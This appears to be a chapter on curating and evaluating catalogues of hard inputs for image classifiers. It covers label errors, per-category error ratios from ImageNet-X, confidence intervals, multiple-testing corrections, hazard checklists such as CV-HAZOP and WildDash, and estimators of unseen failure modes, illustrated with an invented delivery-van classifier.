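Labelling errors matter more in a catalogue than in an ordinary dataset, because a catalogue's inputs are chosen for being difficult. Volkov and colleagues used two models to estimate the labelling errors in ImageNet-A. When the models agreed, they contradicted 14.8% of the labels, compared with 2.6% for the same classes in ImageNet. From the difference, the team calculated that at least 433 of the 7,500 labels are wrong. But this assumes that the models are no more likely to make the same mistake on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet, and ImageNet-A's images were chosen because they fooled two classifiers.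 Some of the 433 may therefore be the models' errors, so a person should check them before changing any labels.

### One label or all the votes

A single label per entry makes scoring simple, since each of the classifier's answers is either right or wrong. Some tests need this certainty, such as the contest proposed in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), which offers prizes for classifiers that resist attack. At least three people review each image, and the contest rejects it if any of them is unsure. This makes disputes unlikely, but it also removes good images. If each reviewer is unsure about 10% of good images, independently of the others, three reviewers will reject about 27% of them.

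Removing every ambiguous entry from a catalogue would discard much of what the curator was looking for. This rule would have excluded at least 38.5% of the CATS4ML pairs. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification*, the organisers' account of the contest, argues that benchmarks without ambiguous examples can't reliably test how a model will perform.

Storing each vote also preserves differences that a single label would lose. If half the raters say "bird" and half say "not bird", they may be using different definitions. If none can tell, the picture probably doesn't contain enough information. Both entries are ambiguous under the 66% rule, but the first needs a clearer definition and the second may need "decline" as its expected response. Votes can also differ by country. For one CATS4ML photograph, 92% of American raters said "bird", while 86% of Indian raters were unsure. Parrish and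 colleagues recommend choosing raters from the communities that the classifier will affect and measuring differences between groups.

The share of raters who choose a label measures their agreement, not the probability that the label is correct. Four out of five people might call a pet ferret a black-footed ferret, even though it almost certainly isn't one. A few votes also give only a rough estimate of what a larger crowd would say. If four out of five raters say "decline", the share of all possible raters who would agree could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. With 19 votes, a nearly even split still has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

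It is best to store all the votes and use a written rule to derive the expected response from them. The van already has such a rule, which requires the classifier to decline when annotators can't tell which scene a frame shows, but it should also state how much disagreement is enough. A developer can then score the classifier separately on clear and ambiguous entries, and recalculate the results if the threshold changes. This only works if each vote is stored with an anonymous rater code, the exact question, the options offered and any model suggestion the rater saw. The rater codes, for example, are needed to run Dawid-Skene later.

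## Scoring a classifier category by category

Labelled entries become a benchmark once the curator fixes the set and decides how to score each response. The set needs a version number because, if the curator adds 50 snowy frames between two tests, a change in the score could come from the new frames or from the classifier.

When the expected response to an entry is a label, the classifier can give the right label, give a wrong one, or decline. When the expected response is to decline, it can only decline or give a label. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, count a wrong label and an accepted OOD input as the same kind of failure, since the user receives a wrong answer either way. Declining a snowy street is also a mistake, but a less dangerous one, so it should have its own column. The delivery van's (invented) results might look like this.

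| Category | Expected response | Inputs | Right label | Wrong answer accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frames | Label | 1,000 | 930 | 20 (2%) | 50 |
| Snow | Label | 200 | 110 | 30 (15%) | 60 |
| Dim frames | Label | 20 | 9 | 6 (30%) | 5 |
| No known scene | Decline | 100 | – | 35 (35%) | 65 |

The ordinary frames are a comparison set, which the developers could draw at random from the deployment log. Without it, they couldn't tell whether 15% is unusual for this classifier. People should label the comparison set as carefully as the catalogue, or differences in labelling will look like differences between categories.

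A single total for the catalogue would mean little, because it depends on how many frames of each category the curator collected. The classifier gives the expected response on 184 of the 320 unusual frames (57.5%), while a system that always declines would do so on 100 (31%). If the curator had collected 900 farmyards instead of 100, always declining would score 80%.

### How ImageNet-X labels its categories

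*ImageNet-X* (Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) provides labels for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and 12,000 training images, so that anyone can break down a classifier's errors by category. Because the labels cover the whole validation set, one can also compare the error rate in each category with the overall rate.

It is hard to say what is unusual about one photograph in isolation. Annotators therefore saw each photograph beside three typical ones of the same class and marked which of sixteen factors made it different:

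- **The object:** pose, colour, shape, texture, pattern, or subcategory (a distinct type within the class, such as a minivan among cars).
- **How much of it is visible:** partial view, blocked by an object, or blocked by a person.
- **The scene:** smaller, larger, brighter, darker, background, multiple objects, or style (a sketch, for instance).

Annotators could mark several factors, and they also described the difference in a sentence and in a word or two. For a cow standing in the sea, one annotator marked pose, background, small size, a partial view and a blocking object, and summed up the difference as "beach, far-away".

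The typical photographs are those that a ResNet-50 labelled correctly with the highest probability. They are easy for other networks too, since 115 more accurate models labelled 99.4% of them correctly on average. "Unusual" in ImageNet-X therefore means different from the photographs that are easy for a particular network, and these may not match a person's idea of, for example, a typical cow.

Two photographs rarely share the same pose or background, so annotators marked pose on about 80% of the validation images and background on 71%. To find the main difference, software compared each annotator's written description with the names of the factors they had marked, and kept the closest match as the "top factor". Most of the analysis uses only the top factor.

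| Factor | Images marked | Images where it is the top factor |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 39,862 | 15,031 |
| Background | 35,467 | 14,743 |
| Subcategory | 3,606 | 586 |
| Texture | 878 | 283 |
| Blocked by an object | 219 | 80 |
| Multiple objects | 1,837 | 41 |

Several people reviewed a subset to check the quality, but each image has only one annotator's answers. The software's choice of top factor also introduces errors. It chose "multiple objects" for only 41 of the 1,837 images marked with that factor, perhaps because people describe the other object by name.

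### The error ratio

Idrissi and colleagues summarise a model's weakness on a factor with the error ratio:

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on the factor) / (1 − overall accuracy)

A ratio of 1 means the model makes errors on those images at its usual rate. The same number has a second reading:

error ratio = P(factor | error) / P(factor)

The error rate on images with a given factor, divided by the overall error rate, is how much more common the factor is among the model's errors than among all images. Suppose a classifier gets 1,600 of 10,000 images wrong, and 64 of those errors fall among the 200 images with unusual texture. Its error rate on those images is 32%, twice the overall 16%. Images with unusual texture also make up 4% of the errors (64/1,600) but 2% of all images (200/10,000), so the ratio is again 2.

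The main example is a Vision Transformer with an overall accuracy of 84%. Its ratios for texture, subcategory and blocked objects were between 2.02 and 2.11. Since its overall error rate is 16%, a ratio of 2.02 means it got about 32% of the images in that category wrong.

The second reading shows why the top factor was needed. Pose is marked on 80% of images and can account for at most 100% of the errors, so its ratio could never exceed 1.25, however badly a model handled unusual poses.

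The ratio can also rise while a classifier improves. If a new version cuts the overall error rate from 20% to 10% and the error rate in snow from 30% to 20%, the ratio for snow rises from 1.5 to 2. A developer who tracked only the ratio would think the new version was worse in snow. A results table should therefore give the error rate next to the ratio.

### What 2,200 models had in common

Idrissi and colleagues ran the analysis on about 2,200 models with different architectures, training methods and amounts of data, and found that the models had similar weaknesses. In a closer look at 209 of them, a model's overall accuracy predicted its accuracy on each factor well. Most did relatively badly on subcategory, texture, shape, objects blocked by other objects, and multiple objects, and relatively well on pose, pattern, colour, background and partial views. The best models had nearly closed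 the gap on style and on objects blocked by a person.

Training on more data raised accuracy across the factors. Training methods designed to improve robustness did not significantly change accuracy on individual factors.

The averages hide differences between groups of classes. The Vision Transformer's errors on ships and snakes were associated with blocked objects, while its errors on clothing and household goods were associated with style, darkness and texture. It handled dogs in unusual poses well but had trouble with unusual breeds.

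A few models did differ. A ResNet-50 trained on labelled images had a ratio of 2.03 in the multiple objects category, against 1.22 for SimCLR, a similar network that learned from unlabelled images. But that category has only 41 images. If both networks had an overall error rate of 25%, the ResNet-50 would have misclassified about eight more of them than SimCLR.

*Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?* (2025) reports a similar analysis of six classifiers on generated images labelled for ten attributes. Again, models with similar overall scores tended to have similar scores on each attribute, and texture was a common weakness. But style and viewpoint were among the weakest attributes in this study, while ImageNet-X found that the best models handled style well and that most handled pose well. A generator prompted for an unusual style may produce more extreme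 images than a photographer would, so the two datasets may be testing different things under the same name.

### Side effects of data augmentation

Developers often train on altered copies of their images, a practice called data augmentation. To see which weaknesses this fixes, Idrissi and colleagues trained ResNet-50s repeatedly, changing only the strength of one alteration and the random seed.

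| Alteration | Error ratio fell for | Error ratio rose for |
|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | Pose, partial view, pattern | Subcategory |
| Colour changes | Colour, brightness | Pose |
| Blurring | Texture, subcategory | Pose |

They conclude that augmentation helps with some factors but also affects unrelated ones, sometimes for the worse. For example, changing the colours of training images might make a classifier more sensitive to pose. However, some of this effect could come from how the ratios are calculated. If each image has one top factor, the average of the ratios, weighted by how common each factor is, must be 1, so when one ratio falls, at least one other has to rise.

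Suppose colour and pose are equally common and each has an error rate of 20%. Augmentation cuts the error rate on colour to 10% and leaves the rate on pose unchanged. The overall error rate falls to 15%, so the ratio of the pose error rate to the overall rate rises from 1 to 1.33, even though the classifier handles unusual poses as well as before. Only the error rates can show whether the augmented networks got worse at pose.

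### How much a small category can show

The van's classifier gave a wrong answer on 6 of 20 dim frames. How far could the true rate be from 30%? The simple margin of error used for random samples works badly for small categories. With no errors in 20 inputs, it gives a margin of zero, as if the classifier could never fail. The Wilson interval avoids this:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

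Here p is the observed error rate, n is the number of inputs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Errors | Inputs | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 6 | 20 | 30% | 15% to 52% |
| 60 | 200 | 30% | 24% to 37% |

Six errors in 20 dim frames are enough to conclude that the classifier does worse on dim frames than on ordinary ones, where its error rate is 2%, but not enough to tell whether it does worse on them than on snow, where the rate is 15%. Testing ten times as many inputs makes the confidence interval for the error rate about a third as wide.

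The same applies to ImageNet-X, where a blocking object is the top factor in 80 images. If a model misclassified 26 of them, its error rate would be about 32%, with an interval of about 23% to 43%. If its overall error rate were 16%, the error ratio could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.7. Ranking blocked objects against texture would be meaningless when both ratios are just above 2.

The interval also assumes that the inputs are independent. Twenty dim frames from one street on one morning are closer to a single observation than to twenty, so the true uncertainty is much larger than the formula gives. Because a curator chose the entries, the interval covers only further inputs collected in the same way, and it can't correct for selection bias such as the curator keeping the darkest frames.

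### False findings among many categories

A table with many categories will usually contain a striking error rate by chance, even if the true rate is the same in every category. Suppose a classifier has a true error rate of 20% on each of sixteen categories and is tested on 20 inputs from each. The chance that at least one category shows seven or more errors, a rate of 35% or higher, is 77%. A developer who picks out the worst category and collects more data for it will probably see its error rate fall in the next test, whether or not the data helped.

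Significance tests have the same problem. A test with a 5% threshold gives a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no real difference. Over sixteen independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%

and with 64 categories, as in NINCO, it is 96%. Idrissi and colleagues used a 5% threshold for each of the sixteen factors when they compared four broad groups of models. If the groups had been identical, about one factor would have shown a difference anyway, so the few small differences they found deserve little weight.

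The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For sixteen categories, a 5% threshold becomes about 0.3%. The matching confidence interval for 60 errors in 200 inputs widens modestly, from 24–37% to about 21–40%.

Correcting for multiple tests requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows, and this affects small samples most. *ShiftGuard* (2026) applies the correction to 315 rules for deciding when to accept a classifier's answer and when to pass the image to a person. Each rule is meant to keep the error rate among accepted answers below 5% or 10%. If the allowed chance of wrongly approving any of the 315 rules is 5%, even a rule that made no mistakes would need 171 accepted images to show that its error rate is below 5%, compared with 59 if it were the only rule. The smallest sets used to check the rules had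 250 images.

A developer can limit the number of tests by listing the important categories before running the classifier. The other categories are still worth browsing for surprises, as long as any surprise is then tested on new entries.

### Weighting categories by their frequency in use

Suppose a catalogue has two categories of equal size. The classifier gets 40% of the first wrong and 10% of the second, so its average error rate on the catalogue is 25%. If the first category makes up 1% of the inputs in use and the second makes up the rest, the expected error rate in use is

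0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 10% = 10.3%

The difference matters when choosing between classifiers. A second classifier with error rates of 20% and 12% averages 16% on the catalogue and looks much better than the first. In use, its error rate would be 12.1%, which is worse than the first classifier's.

The weights have to come from a random sample of the deployment log. People only need to note each sampled input's category, without checking the classifier's answer. But weighting corrects only the mix of categories, not unrepresentative examples within a category. If the curator filled "snow" with blizzards, the measured 40% error rate overstates the rate in ordinary snow.

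Frequency also changes which failures seem worth fixing. Texture has one of the Vision Transformer's highest error ratios, but it is the top factor in only 283 images. An error rate of 32% on those is about 91 errors, or 1% of the roughly 8,000 that the model makes on the whole validation set. If pose had a ratio of just 0.8, its 15,031 images would still contribute about 1,900 errors. (ImageNet's mix of photographs is itself nothing like a van's, so these weights are only an illustration.)

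A category with a low weight can still matter. Black frames are so rare that they hardly affect the van's error rate, but the developers may still want to fix a fault that switches on the headlights at random. The results should show each category's error rate, how often it occurs in use, and how serious its errors are, so that readers can weigh these for themselves.

### Why an association is not a cause

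Idrissi and colleagues suggest that label errors might explain part of the models' apparent weakness on some factors. They used an earlier relabelling of ImageNet to check the original labels, and found that these were least accurate on the same factors where the models were weakest. A high error ratio for texture is therefore not proof that unusual textures cause the errors.

The effect can be large. Let w be the share of wrong labels in a category and e the classifier's true error rate. If the classifier's answer never matches a wrong label, then

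apparent error rate = w + (1 − w) × e

Wrong labels can make a classifier seem worse at one category than another when it is equally good at both. If it truly misclassifies 10% of the images in each category, its apparent error rate is 14.5% where 5% of the labels are wrong and 32.5% where 25% are wrong.

Images that every model gets wrong are especially likely to be mislabelled. *Hard or Mislabeled?* examined the 1,892 ImageNet validation images that all 66 networks in one group misclassified. Among those that annotators could decide on, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole validation set. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object. Shared weaknesses across 2,200 models are therefore what we would expect if all the models were scored against the same faulty labels.

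Labels can be incomplete as well as wrong. Volkov and colleagues found that a third of the validation images show objects from more than one class. A model that names the second object in one of these images is marked wrong under the original labels, which could account for some of the errors in the "multiple objects" category. Their new labels cover the same 50,000 images as ImageNet-X, so anyone can use them to recalculate the error ratios. If the ratio for texture falls to about 1, the original labels were the reason it was high.

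Even with correct labels, a difference in scores between categories could have other explanations. Photographs of dogs differ from typical examples of their class mostly in pose and background, while photographs of clothing and household goods differ mostly in pattern and colour. Comparing the scores for pose and pattern therefore partly compares dogs with clothes. Comparing images within one class removes this difference, but soon leaves very few images in each category.

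A controlled comparison changes one factor and keeps everything else the same. To test texture, one could photograph the same sheep from the same spot before and after shearing, then use a paired test. Both photographs would have the same class, background and label, even if the label were wrong, so none of these could cause a drop in accuracy. If the classifier failed more often on the shorn sheep, the shearing would be responsible. The augmentation experiments were controlled in this sense, since the networks differed only in the alteration's strength and the random seed. They can show that colour changes in training affect the pattern of errors, but not why any particular photograph is hard.

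### Whether confidence reveals the failures

A failure does less harm if the classifier's confidence is low, because the system can then decline to answer or refer the input to a person. For each category, a developer should therefore test whether wrong answers have lower confidence than right ones. The AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

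Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, ran this test on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on three sets of unusual images: ImageNet-R, which includes drawings and toys; ObjectNet, an independent collection of photographs of familiar classes in varied conditions; and ImageNet-A, which is adversarially filtered. The table gives the AUROC with the MSP as the measure of confidence, except in the last column, which uses their own improved score, CANARY.

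| Network | Ordinary | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-A, CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 87.8% | 82.7% | 82.2% | 68.4% | 68.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 87.1% | 83.7% | 81.8% | 69.8% | 71.2% |
| Swin-B | 86.1% | 82.0% | 79.4% | 66.9% | 68.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 87.6% | 82.4% | 81.0% | 55.4% | 55.6% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 84.8% | 81.3% | 80.2% | 62.4% | 64.0% |

Confidence remains informative on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. It is much less informative on ImageNet-A, where the ResNet-50's confidence is barely better than chance at identifying errors. The filtering probably explains some of this, because its 15% rule removed near misses, which are the errors that low confidence would reveal.

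CANARY adds a second signal to the MSP. It takes the network's internal features, removes the directions in which they vary most, and measures how far the remainder lies from training images of the predicted class. It then puts this distance and the MSP on a common scale and combines them, using a weight chosen on ordinary images. Across five networks and 77 test sets each, the combination ranked errors at least as well as the MSP in 379 of 385 cases and was only slightly worse in the other six. But the gains are small, at most 1.6 percentage points on ImageNet-A and 2.8 on ImageNet-R. Shin and Kim point out that CANARY can't detect an error if the input's features are typical of the wrong class.

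A good AUROC doesn't guarantee that a threshold accepts few wrong answers. Suppose a threshold accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, both on ordinary images and in a difficult category.

| | Error rate before rejecting any | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 16% | 67.2% | 4.8% | 7% |
| Difficult category | 60% | 32% | 18% | 36% |

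Confidence separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in both rows, but more than a third of the accepted answers in the difficult category are wrong. A benchmark should report this error rate (last column) for each category as well as the AUROC.

The best score for catching new classes may be a poor one for catching wrong labels, and vice versa. On NINCO's new classes, Mahalanobis distance with a ViT had the lowest average FPR of any combination tested. When Shin and Kim used it to rank a ViT's own errors on corrupted images, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, its average AUROC was 42%, worse than guessing, while the MSP averaged 85%. The two studies may have used different versions of the network, but the contrast is still large enough to matter.

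Li and colleagues therefore propose two scores, each with its own threshold. The system accepts an answer only if one score suggests that the input is in-distribution and the other suggests that the label is right. They measure the result with an F1 score, where precision is the share of accepted inputs with a correct label and recall is the share of all in-distribution inputs that the system both accepts and labels correctly.

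With an ImageNet classifier, the MSP alone reached an F1 of 70.6% when the OOD inputs were similar to the training images, as in NINCO, and 79.1% when they were very different. Adding the best second score raised F1 only to 70.7% and 79.6%. The error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all acceptance rates, fell by more, from 24.1% to 22.6% for similar inputs and from 9.8% to 7.7% for very different ones.

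These results overstate the benefit of the second score, because Li and colleagues picked the best thresholds using the test set. An extra threshold can't make the best result worse, since it can always be set to accept everything. In practice, developers have to choose the thresholds in advance. Li and colleagues tried this with a smaller classifier, choosing thresholds with one set of OOD images and testing on another. The second score raised the F1 from 24.4% to 26.0%, but the best thresholds for the new images would have given 31.9%. Choosing thresholds on the wrong kind of OOD input lowered the F1 by far more than the second score raised it. The van's developers should therefore set their thresholds on one part of the catalogue and report results on another, and check a category that they left out when setting the thresholds.

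## Estimating which failures the catalogue misses

A results table has no row for a category that nobody thought of. The delivery van's developers can report an error rate for snow because somebody collected snowy frames. If the catalogue contains no frames of wet roads, the table looks the same whether or not the classifier fails on them.

Coverage is how much of the relevant range of failures a catalogue contains, and people measure it against different things. A safety engineer with a list of known hazards may want an entry for every hazard. A tester will also want entries for combinations of hazards, such as snow at night. Developers can check both by counting entries, but they have to estimate how many failure modes exist that nobody has listed or seen.

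### Building a hazard checklist from guide words

People who list hazards from memory mostly list past failures. Safety engineers have a procedure for getting beyond these, called a hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015), in *CV-HAZOP*, applied it to computer vision in five steps:

1. Model the system as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, travels through a medium such as air, meets objects and reaches a camera, which turns it into data for an algorithm.
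2. Divide the model into parts. They used seven: light sources, the medium, single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm.
3. List the parameters that describe each part. For the medium, these are transparency, colour, texture, wave properties and particles.
4. Combine every parameter with every guide word, a short expression for a deviation, such as "no", "less", "part of" or "faster".
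5. Have experts work out what each combination could mean, what it would lead to, and whether that would harm the result.

The table shows some of the resulting entries, slightly simplified.

| Part | Parameter | Guide word | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | Intensity | More | Lit objects are overexposed |
| Object | Texture | No | The object looks uniform, so the algorithm can't match points on it |
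| Group of objects | Positions | Spatial periodic | The algorithm confuses similar objects in a regular pattern |
| Camera optics | Aperture | Where else | The algorithm takes a reflection inside the lens for an object |
| Camera electronics | Exposure | Less | The image is too dark to show details |

The 52 parameters and 17 guide words gave 884 combinations. At least three of the researchers worked on each part of the system and then compared their answers. Some combinations mean nothing, such as "close" applied to the camera's electronics, while others have several meanings. The finished checklist has 947 entries. In a shorter account, Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger say the analysis took nine experts a year.

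The van's developers could have used this method to predict the black frame before any shutter stuck, by combining "exposure" with "no". But the method is less suited to failures that come from what a particular classifier has learned. Neither a clear photograph of a doughnut nor an X-ray showing a chest drain deviates from what the camera's designers expected. The checklist treats the algorithm as generic, so it would probably have missed both.

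### How much of the checklist existing test sets covered

Zendel and colleagues tried the checklist on stereo vision, where an algorithm estimates distances by matching points between two cameras' images. Six experts went through the 947 entries. They judged 552 irrelevant to the task, could not assess 106 from images alone, and kept the other 289. They then looked for at least one example of each in three widely used test sets.

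| Test set | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 (indoor scenes) | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 (indoor scenes) | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI (street scenes) | 194 | 76 | 26% |

Even if no hazard appeared in more than one set, the three together would cover 167 hazards and miss 122 (42%). Size was a poor guide to coverage, since Middlebury 2014 has fewer image pairs than Middlebury 2006 but many more of the hazards. The sets mostly lacked effects of the air, the sensor, and several light sources acting together.

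A checklist is useful only if its hazards cause errors. The experts therefore outlined the affected area in each image, and the team ran six stereo algorithms. For every algorithm and test set, the error rate inside the outlines was 1.05 to 2.23 times the rate over the whole image. Boxes of the same size placed at random had about the same error rate as the whole image. This is good evidence that experts using the checklist can point to difficult areas. The evidence for the checklist itself would be stronger if another group of experts had marked difficult areas without it.

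Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) described a second audit in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*. They found that the entries were worded so generically that different analysts interpreted the same one in considerably different ways. They therefore rewrote the list for stereo vision, stating as precisely as possible what an image must show. For example, "medium, less, transparency" became fog or haze that reduces visibility with distance. Many of the reworded entries were duplicates, and removing them left 117.

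At least two people then examined each test set. They required the hazard to affect a reasonably large part of the image and the correct distances to be known there. Across five groups of test sets, they found 48 of the 117 hazards (41%). No set contained any example of another 50, including a cracked lens, dried mud on one of the lenses, and a cloud of pollen or small leaves. (The remaining 19 were apparently disputed or unsuitable for scoring.)

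The two audits also show how much a coverage percentage depends on the list. KITTI contained 26% of the hazards on the original list but only 12% (14 of 117) of those on the new one, even though the second audit also included a later edition of KITTI. The percentage fell because the new list had fewer duplicates and stricter conditions for counting a hazard as present. A coverage figure is therefore meaningful only alongside the list and the counting rule, and even 100% would mean only that the curator had found everything on the list. The original generic checklist of 947 entries was incomplete, since it had grown to more than 1,000 by 2018.

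### WildDash: collecting images to match the hazards

The audits examined test sets that other people had built. In *WildDash*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues built their own benchmark of driving scenes for segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel. They started from the hazards and looked for images to match, taking frames from YouTube dashcam videos that contained at least one hazard.

The researchers wanted a separate result for each hazard, but they could not find enough images and could not always tell hazards apart. A blurred frame, for example, may come from movement or a badly focused camera. They therefore merged the hazards into ten groups, such as blur, overexposure and particles in the air, and rated each group in each frame as absent, slight or severe.

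The hidden part of the benchmark has 141 driving scenes and 15 "negative test cases", on which a segmentation network is expected to fail. These include an aquarium, an anthill and an upside-down street. The best response is usually to mark the image as invalid, but the benchmark also accepts labels that still make sense, such as "car" for a car in the upside-down street.

The table gives some scores for a network trained on 18,000 street photographs from around the world. Each score measures how well the predicted regions overlap with the correct ones, and higher is better.

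| Hazard | Absent | Slight | Severe | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 32.2 | 23.5 | 17.0 | 0.47 |
| Underexposure | 31.5 | 31.0 | 20.8 | 0.34 |
| Blur | 31.0 | 28.6 | 32.8 | 0.08 |
| Particles | 30.2 | 29.3 | 29.3 | 0.03 |

The last column summarises each row:

impact = 1 − min(slight, severe) / max(absent, slight)

The score for slight cases appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the impact can never be negative. A hazard that makes no difference will therefore usually get a small positive impact by chance. Blur has an impact of 0.08, even though the network did better on severely blurred frames than on sharp ones.

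The figure for particles is low for a different reason. The group combines fog, heavy rain and light snow, and Zendel and colleagues found that the network's performance varied a lot within it and planned to split it. Merging hazards makes it easier to fill every group with images, but a hazard that the classifier handles badly can still go unnoticed in a full group.

Its successor, WildDash 2, has 5,032 video frames from over 150 countries, and its makers searched for difficult scenes. *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Zendel, Schörghuber et al., 2022) reports how many frames contain each hazard in severe form. Another object or the edge of the image hides part of a person or vehicle in 41% of frames. Severe particles appear in 1.9%, unusual vehicles or clothing in 0.5% (about 25 frames), and strong lens distortion in 0.1% (about 5). The first WildDash included some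 artificially distorted frames, but the team wanted only real scenes in the new set, and the public videos they used didn't contain strong distortion.

They also tested whether each hazard affected a network's scores. The effect was statistically significant for seven of the ten groups, including particles, which lowered the score by 30%. It was not significant for distortion or for unusual vehicles and clothing, but there were so few severe cases that this is hardly evidence that the network can handle these hazards. If a classifier made no errors on five distorted images, the 95% Wilson interval for its error rate would extend to 43%. A coverage table should therefore give the number of entries for each hazard, because a tick shows only that there is at least one.

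### Covering combinations of conditions

A classifier may handle snow and darkness separately but fail when they occur together. Suppose the van's developers care about five conditions, each present or absent: night, snow, a dirty lens, a partly blocked view, and a new model of camera. There are 2⁵ = 32 full combinations, which is manageable, but ten conditions would give 1,024 and twenty would give over a million.

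Testers often settle for covering every pair of settings rather than all 32 combinations. The five conditions form 10 pairs, and each pair has four possible settings (both present, both absent, or either one present alone), which makes 40 pairs of settings. A single frame covers ten of these, one for each pair of conditions, and the following six frames cover all 40.

| Frame | Night | Snow | Dirty lens | Blocked view | New camera |
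|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For example, frame 1 has neither night nor snow, frame 2 has only night, frame 3 has both and frame 5 has only snow. Five conditions need at least six frames, and six suitably arranged frames are also enough for ten conditions. Treating the van's four classes as a further condition raises the minimum to eight, because each class has to appear both with and without each hazard.

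Covering all the pairs doesn't cover all the larger combinations. Five conditions have 80 three-way settings, and six frames can include at most 60. These frames never show snow, a new camera and a blocked view together, so they would miss a failure that needs all three. A single frame per pair also gives little information about the error rate. If the classifier gets frame 4 wrong, the cause could be any of its conditions, some combination of them, or something else in the picture. It is better to treat the six frames as recipes and collect several dozen inputs for each.

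Large collections can miss pairs of conditions too. In the ImageNet-X labels, annotators marked 95 of the 50,000 validation images as unusually bright and 105 as showing an object partly blocked by a person. If the two conditions were unrelated, the expected number of images with both would be 95 × 105 / 50,000 ≈ 0.2. The validation set therefore probably has no such image, and certainly not enough to measure an error rate. A curator who needs images with both conditions will have to photograph or generate them.

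### Estimating the number of unseen failure modes

Checklists and pairs cover only conditions that somebody has named, so we don't know how many failure modes remain unnoticed. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate the number of species in a forest from the animals they have caught. If they have caught many species only once, there are probably more to find.

Suppose the van's developers draw random frames from the deployment log until they have 200 failures, and sort these into 24 failure modes. Eight modes appear once and five appear twice. The Good-Turing estimator, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next failure belongs to a new mode:

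P(new mode) ≈ f₁ / n = 8 / 200 = 4%

Here f₁ is the number of modes seen exactly once and n is the number of failures. To see why this works, imagine removing one of the 200 failures at random and then treating it as the next one to arrive. It would look new only if no other failure in the sample belonged to its mode, and that is true of 8 of the 200. The margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(f₁ + 2f₂) / n = 1.96 × √18 / 200 ≈ 4 percentage points

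where f₂ is the number of modes seen exactly twice. The true chance could therefore be almost zero or as high as about 8%.

The Chao1 estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives a lower bound on the total number of modes:

total modes ≥ S + f₁² / (2f₂) = 24 + 64 / 10 ≈ 30

S is the number of modes seen so far, so the estimate is that at least six remain unseen. The formula comes from assuming that each mode turns up in the sample at random, at its own average rate λ. The chances of seeing the mode never, once and twice are then e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. If every mode had the same rate, the expected number of unseen modes would be exactly f₁²/(2f₂), using the expected values of f₁ and f₂. If the rates differ, the number can only be larger. (When no mode appears exactly twice, statisticians use f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)) instead of f₁²/(2f₂), which would give a total of about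 29 here.)

The estimate of 30 is uncertain, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 25 to 54. It also can't rule out hundreds of very rare modes. A mode that accounts for one failure in 10,000 has a 2% chance of appearing among 200 failures, and many such modes could share the 4%. Neither estimate measures severity, so the developers may decide that 4% is low enough to stop looking when the next new mode could be one that switches off the headlights at night.

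Software testers use the same estimators in fuzzing, where they run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. They count each newly reached part of the program as a new species, and use the number of parts reached only once to help decide whether to continue. Generating inputs takes little effort, and software automatically records which parts of the program ran. Collecting a classifier's failures takes much more work. At the van's error rate of 0.8%, people would have to label about 25,000 random frames to find 200 failures, and then sort those failures into modes.

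### When the estimates break down

The estimators assume that the failures are a random sample, that one failure doesn't make another of the same mode more likely, that the frequency of each mode stays constant, and that everyone sorts failures the same way. A hand-picked catalogue breaks the first assumption, and the resulting selection bias can produce almost any estimate.

For example, one curator keeps a single example of each of the 24 modes. Every mode appears once, so the Good-Turing estimate is 24/24, or 100%. Another curator finds the same 24 modes but searches for ten more examples of every rare one. No mode appears only once, so the estimate is 0%. The estimates differ only because the curators chose their entries differently, so neither is evidence about what happens on the road.

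Suppose a limit on common modes, like the one in ImageNet-A that allows each confusion at most 15 times, reduces the van's 200 failures to 120 without affecting the rare modes. The Good-Turing estimate rises from 4% to 6.7% (8/120), but the Chao1 estimate stays at 30 because it doesn't use the total number of failures.

Even a random sample can break the other assumptions. One stuck shutter may produce hundreds of black frames in a morning, so the developers should count incidents rather than frames. A log from August can't be used to estimate how many new modes will appear in winter. The estimates are also sensitive to how failures are sorted into modes. If two of the eight modes seen once turn out to be the same, there are 23 modes, of which six appear once and six appear twice. The estimated number of unseen modes then falls from about six to three, and the Good-Turing estimate falls to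 3%. Careless sorting tends to raise both estimates, because an annotator who gives an old mode a new name adds a mode that appears only once.

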